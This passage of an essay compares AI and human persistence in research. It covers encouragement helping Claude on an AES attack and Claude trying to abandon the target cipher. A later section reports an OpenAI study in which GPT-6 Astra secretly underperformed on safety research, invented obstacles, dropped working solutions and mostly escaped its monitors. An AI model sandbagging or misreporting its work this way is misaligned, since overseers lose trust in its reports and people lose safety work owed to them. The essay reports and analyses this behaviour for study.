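In the August attempt, the staff member mostly encouraged Claude, with messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". According to Anthropic, this seems to have helped Claude overcome its initial doubt that it could make progress.

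Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) gives a more detailed record. A researcher asked the model Claude Mythos Preview to find a better attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Claude first replied that improvement was impossible and that "there's nothing easy to find". The researcher told it that models tend not to try such problems because they think them impossible. Claude then rewrote the instructions for its own agents, telling them to look for genuinely new ideas.

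Over the next three days the researcher sent only three more substantive messages. In the first, the researcher asked for new attacks of the kind a top researcher would look for, because Claude was still trying simple ones. By the following morning Claude was proposing to switch to a different cipher, and the researcher wrote, "no we don't want to change the targets". In the last message, the researcher said that easy findings weren't enough. Claude eventually found an attack on a weakened version of AES, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. It was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack.

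Soares said that a long task needs something that keeps bringing the effort back to its target. Wiles did this for himself for seven years, while in this case the researcher did it for Claude in a few sentences. Christiano had proposed testing whether a system resists when asked to pursue a different goal. Claude had the opposite problem, since it was more willing to give up the goal than the researcher who had set it.

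Encouragement could have worked in more than one way. Suppose an easy result is worth 2 and certain, while a major one is worth 100. A solver who puts the chance of the major result at 1% should take the easy one, because 1% of 100 is 1. If encouragement raises her estimate to 5%, trying for the major result is worth 5, so she should try for it. Here encouragement changes the probabilities *P(r | x)* in Yudkowsky's formula. Telling her that easy results don't count also favors the major result, but by changing the scores *s(r)*. The AES messages did both. Neither change requires anything like the pride or pleasure that a person might feel at being told to believe in herself.

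The encouragement may not have been what helped. Anthropic describes no comparison, for this attempt or the August one, in which Claude got the same amount of time and a neutral instruction to continue. A report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has the same limitation. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, someone told the model to spend at least eight hours on a problem before giving up, and an hour later it produced a proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, a 50-year-old problem about covering networks with loops. The instruction may have stopped the model from giving up early, or the model might have succeeded without it.

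Low expectations do hold models back in simpler cases. *AI models need moral support to make discoveries* (2026) gives the example of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves with ten discs. DeepSeek-R1 calculated this number, then said it was impossible to write out all the moves. The paper also describes a test of a small model that had been modified to remove its tendency to refuse requests. Being willing to try wasn't enough for this model to solve the puzzle with eight discs, as it went wrong about halfway through.

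Some of Schoenfeld's students gave up early because they had learned from short exercises to expect quick answers. Claude may similarly have learned its pessimism from what people wrote about famous problems, and about AI, before models could solve those problems. Anthropic also suggests this explanation.

A team can also make up for one member's pessimism. In the same cryptography project, two of Claude's agents investigated the same idea for attacking HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. One rejected it too early, but the other made it work, and after exchanging messages both agreed that the attack was sound. A person working alone might have dropped the idea for good.

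### When the purpose of the work changes

OpenAI has found that the purpose of a task can also affect how well a model performs. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), the company reported that its model GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on AI safety research without admitting it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

OpenAI gave models matched coding tasks that it described either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference. Because the tasks were matched, this comparison provides better evidence than the stories about encouragement do that something other than difficulty affected the results.

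The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks, for example, involved teaching models to evade the systems that monitor them, and OpenAI thought openly refusing such tasks would arguably have been right. The model didn't refuse openly, and the company's monitors mostly missed what it was doing. This is also a more serious example of how a model's account of its own work can mislead, because anyone who believed the invented obstacles would have concluded that the task was too hard.

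The finding matters for the 2021 argument because the score seems to depend on something outside the problem. A student looking for a lemma can ignore what the theorem is for, but GPT-6 Astra apparently took account of what its code was for, even though the purpose didn't affect whether the code was correct. It could have had a preference about how AI research turns out, which would be a step towards broader agency. Or certain words in a request may have triggered a habit of working badly, without any preference about the future.

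OpenAI didn't find the exact cause, but the two explanations would lead to different behaviour. If the model had a preference about results, it should work well on a task described as safety research once it had good reason to think the research would do no harm. It should also underperform on harmful work that nobody had called safety research. If it had a habit tied to words like "safety research", it would underperform on the first task and work well on the second.

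### Needed for the problem, or learned from people?

A model may resemble a person because the problem requires it or because the model learned from what people wrote. Models use subgoals mostly because problems require them, since a proof with many steps is very hard to find without aiming at some of those steps first. The Logic Theorist created subproblems without having read any human text, although people had designed it to do so. Control, or deciding what to try next, is similar, because any solver with limited time has to do it. But the form it takes in language models, with phrases like "Wait" and "Let me check", does seem to come from people.

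Pessimism about famous problems belongs to the second group. People and language models both learn from others which problems are supposed to be impossible, but a solver does not need such beliefs. AlphaZero was trained by playing against itself, not on text claiming that a game was too hard for computers.

The motives that keep a mathematician working for years depend more on human life, and Claude could do without most of them, as the agents behind the Navier–Stokes proof did. Alpöge's timeline of the main steps towards the Riemann proof begins on 6 October 2026, about six weeks before he announced the proof. During those weeks Claude had no career to look after, Anthropic was responsible for the computers it ran on, and someone could start another session if one ended badly.

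It is harder to tell whether GPT-6 Astra responds to the purpose of its work as people do. People learn to care about what their work is for by growing up among others, and a model could pick up the same concern from their writing. But GPT-5.6 Sol presumably learned from similar writing, and it performed about equally well under both descriptions. OpenAI also found that the gap in GPT-6 Astra's performance between the two descriptions grew during reinforcement learning, so imitation of people is unlikely to be the whole explanation.
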